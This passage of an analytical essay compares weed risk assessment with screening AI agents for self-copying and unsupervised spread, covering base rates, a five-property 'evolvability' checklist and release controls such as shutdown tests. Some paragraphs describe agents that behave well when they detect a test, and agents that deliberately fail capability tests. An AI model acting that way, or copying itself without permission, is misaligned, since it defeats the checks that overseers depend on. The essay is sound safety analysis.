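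*Weed risk assessment*, a 2012 review by the ecologist Philip Hulme, argues that these assessments are usually not accurate enough when base rates are low, even after allowing for costs and benefits. Yet Hulme also co-wrote a later defence with 25 others, *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*. The two positions are compatible if a poor forecast can still be a useful part of a larger system.

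The economic argument seems the stronger one for Australian garden plants, since it held up under assumptions chosen to weaken it. But although it justifies refusing the plants on a list, it doesn't show that most of them are weeds. Caley and colleagues similarly describe the system's decisions as sometimes inaccurate, but consistent with a high expected cost of letting in a weed by mistake.

### Agents without a record

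The same calculation applies to a test for power-seeking or self-copying in AI agents, but the base rate is unknown. No known population of agents has established itself in an open environment, but that doesn't make the rate zero. If 1,000 independent types of agent had each had a fair chance to establish and none had done so, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% range). Nobody knows how many types have had such a chance. Thousands of agents built on the same few models don't count as thousands of independent cases, and newer agents may succeed where older ones couldn't.

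The most useful evidence about a plant is whether it has spread elsewhere, and the equivalent evidence is also largely missing for AI agents. Assessors asked "Has this agent spread without permission elsewhere?" will nearly always answer "no" or "unknown", because the agent is new. The OpenAI agents on DseWiki left a record, but their successors may run on a different model with different tools. Assessors would have to rely mostly on traits, which are the weaker part of the Australian questionnaire.

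Australia's rule for poorly known plants, if applied to AI agents, would keep a poorly known one off the market until someone had studied it further. For plants, this can mean growing the species under supervision, which Smith warned could be slow, expensive and hazardous. Developers can study an agent much faster, but they would need to test it in groups as well as alone, since cooperation can change whether a population grows. These trials could gradually build up the missing record if developers shared the results.

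Agents that can tell they are being tested would make the results less reliable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and half of those 20 behave well whenever they detect a test. The test then catches 9 dangerous agents instead of 18, while false alarms stay at 294. Of the 697 agents that pass, 11 are dangerous, or 1.6%, which is hardly better than the 2% among all 1,000. Passing was the reliable result in the plant example, but concealment makes it much less useful here.

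Pretence is less of a problem for tests of what an agent can do than for tests of what it tends to do. An agent asked to copy itself to another machine can fail on purpose, but it can't succeed unless it has the ability. A successful copy is therefore good evidence that the agent can copy itself, while a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't.

Whether screening would be worthwhile depends on costs that nobody knows. Lodge and colleagues' first reason probably holds for many agents, because a customer who can't have one scheduling assistant can use another. It is less likely to hold for a company's most capable new model, which may have no close substitute and may earn billions. An established population of agents could also do far more damage than a weed. If that damage were a thousand times the value of an ordinary agent, a test would be worth using even if it gave 300 false alarms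 for every correct one.

### Rana and Singh's proposal

Rana and Singh, whose July 2026 letter to PNAS asked for measurable thresholds, want developers to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks. It would ask whether the whole system around a model could "become a lineage". They list five properties to examine:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person
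- whether prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later instances
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting its instructions or merging models
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, market success or evading removal
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or other means

The second, third and fourth items closely follow Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Rana and Singh think the need is urgent because agents are already acquiring some of these properties. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run.

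Under one proposal, developers would record what each prompt, memory, tool and modified model was derived from. A system would also have to meet explicit conditions before release. It could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would run in a restricted environment. An independent party would log its riskier actions, and it would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance, including some in unfamiliar conditions.

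The assessment is incomplete as a forecast. Rana and Singh present no data and give no rule for combining the five answers. If one worrying property were enough to stop a release, almost any agent with a web browser would be stopped. If stopping a release required all five, a worm that copied itself exactly would be allowed because its copies don't vary, even though it could still spread across a network. Evolvability affects what a population may become after many rounds of copying, but the first outbreak may need only copying and access.

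Restricting how agents are released is more promising than forecasting which ones will be dangerous. An agent that cannot obtain computing power is less dangerous even if people have misjudged its intentions. But developers would have to keep checking that a restriction works after release. People assumed, for example, that the grass carp in Lake Erie were sterile until researchers found fertile ones nearby.

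Most developers would also have to adopt the conditions for them to protect other people. Lodge and colleagues describe a "weakest link" problem among neighbouring governments, in which an invasion is likely to start in or spread from the place that tolerates the most risk. Even if one careful company refuses to release a model, another could let anyone download a close equivalent.

### What validation would require

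To validate an assessment of agents, researchers would have to show that its scores predict what agents do later, for example in trials on a closed network. Lonsdale lists common faults in the tests of weed assessments, and researchers could avoid most of them when testing assessments of agents.

| Fault in tests of weed assessments | What a test of agents would need |
|---|---|
| Researchers build and test the system on the same unusual sample of plants | New agents, in roughly the mix that developers propose to release |
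| Assessors already know which plants are weeds | Scores fixed before anyone knows the outcome |
| Researchers drop species with too little information | Every agent stays in the count, including those with missing answers |
| Measurements come from plants that have already invaded | Measurements from before release, on the developer's own systems |
| Related species count as independent cases | Results grouped by the underlying model |
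| A plant that looks harmless now may spread much later | Repeated trials over time and under changed conditions |

Different teams would also have to apply the questions in the same way. In *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues (2010) found that tests of the Australian questionnaire differed in the share of invaders among the species tested and in how much evidence an answer required. These differences had little effect on overall accuracy in their Florida data, but more consistent methods would have made results from different regions easier to compare.

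It is harder to measure how well an assessment detects dangerous agents when those agents are rare. If 2% of agents are dangerous, a trial of 1,000 agents would include only about 20 dangerous ones. An assessment that caught 18 of 20 would have a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If only one agent in 1,000 is dangerous, the trial would include about one, which is too few to give a useful estimate of the detection rate.

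Researchers could get round this by building several hundred agents to spread and measuring the detection rate on them, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary agents. They could then calculate the results for a range of base rates, as Smith did for weeds. However, agents built to spread are probably easier to catch than agents that spread unexpectedly, so developers should treat a detection rate measured this way as an upper limit.
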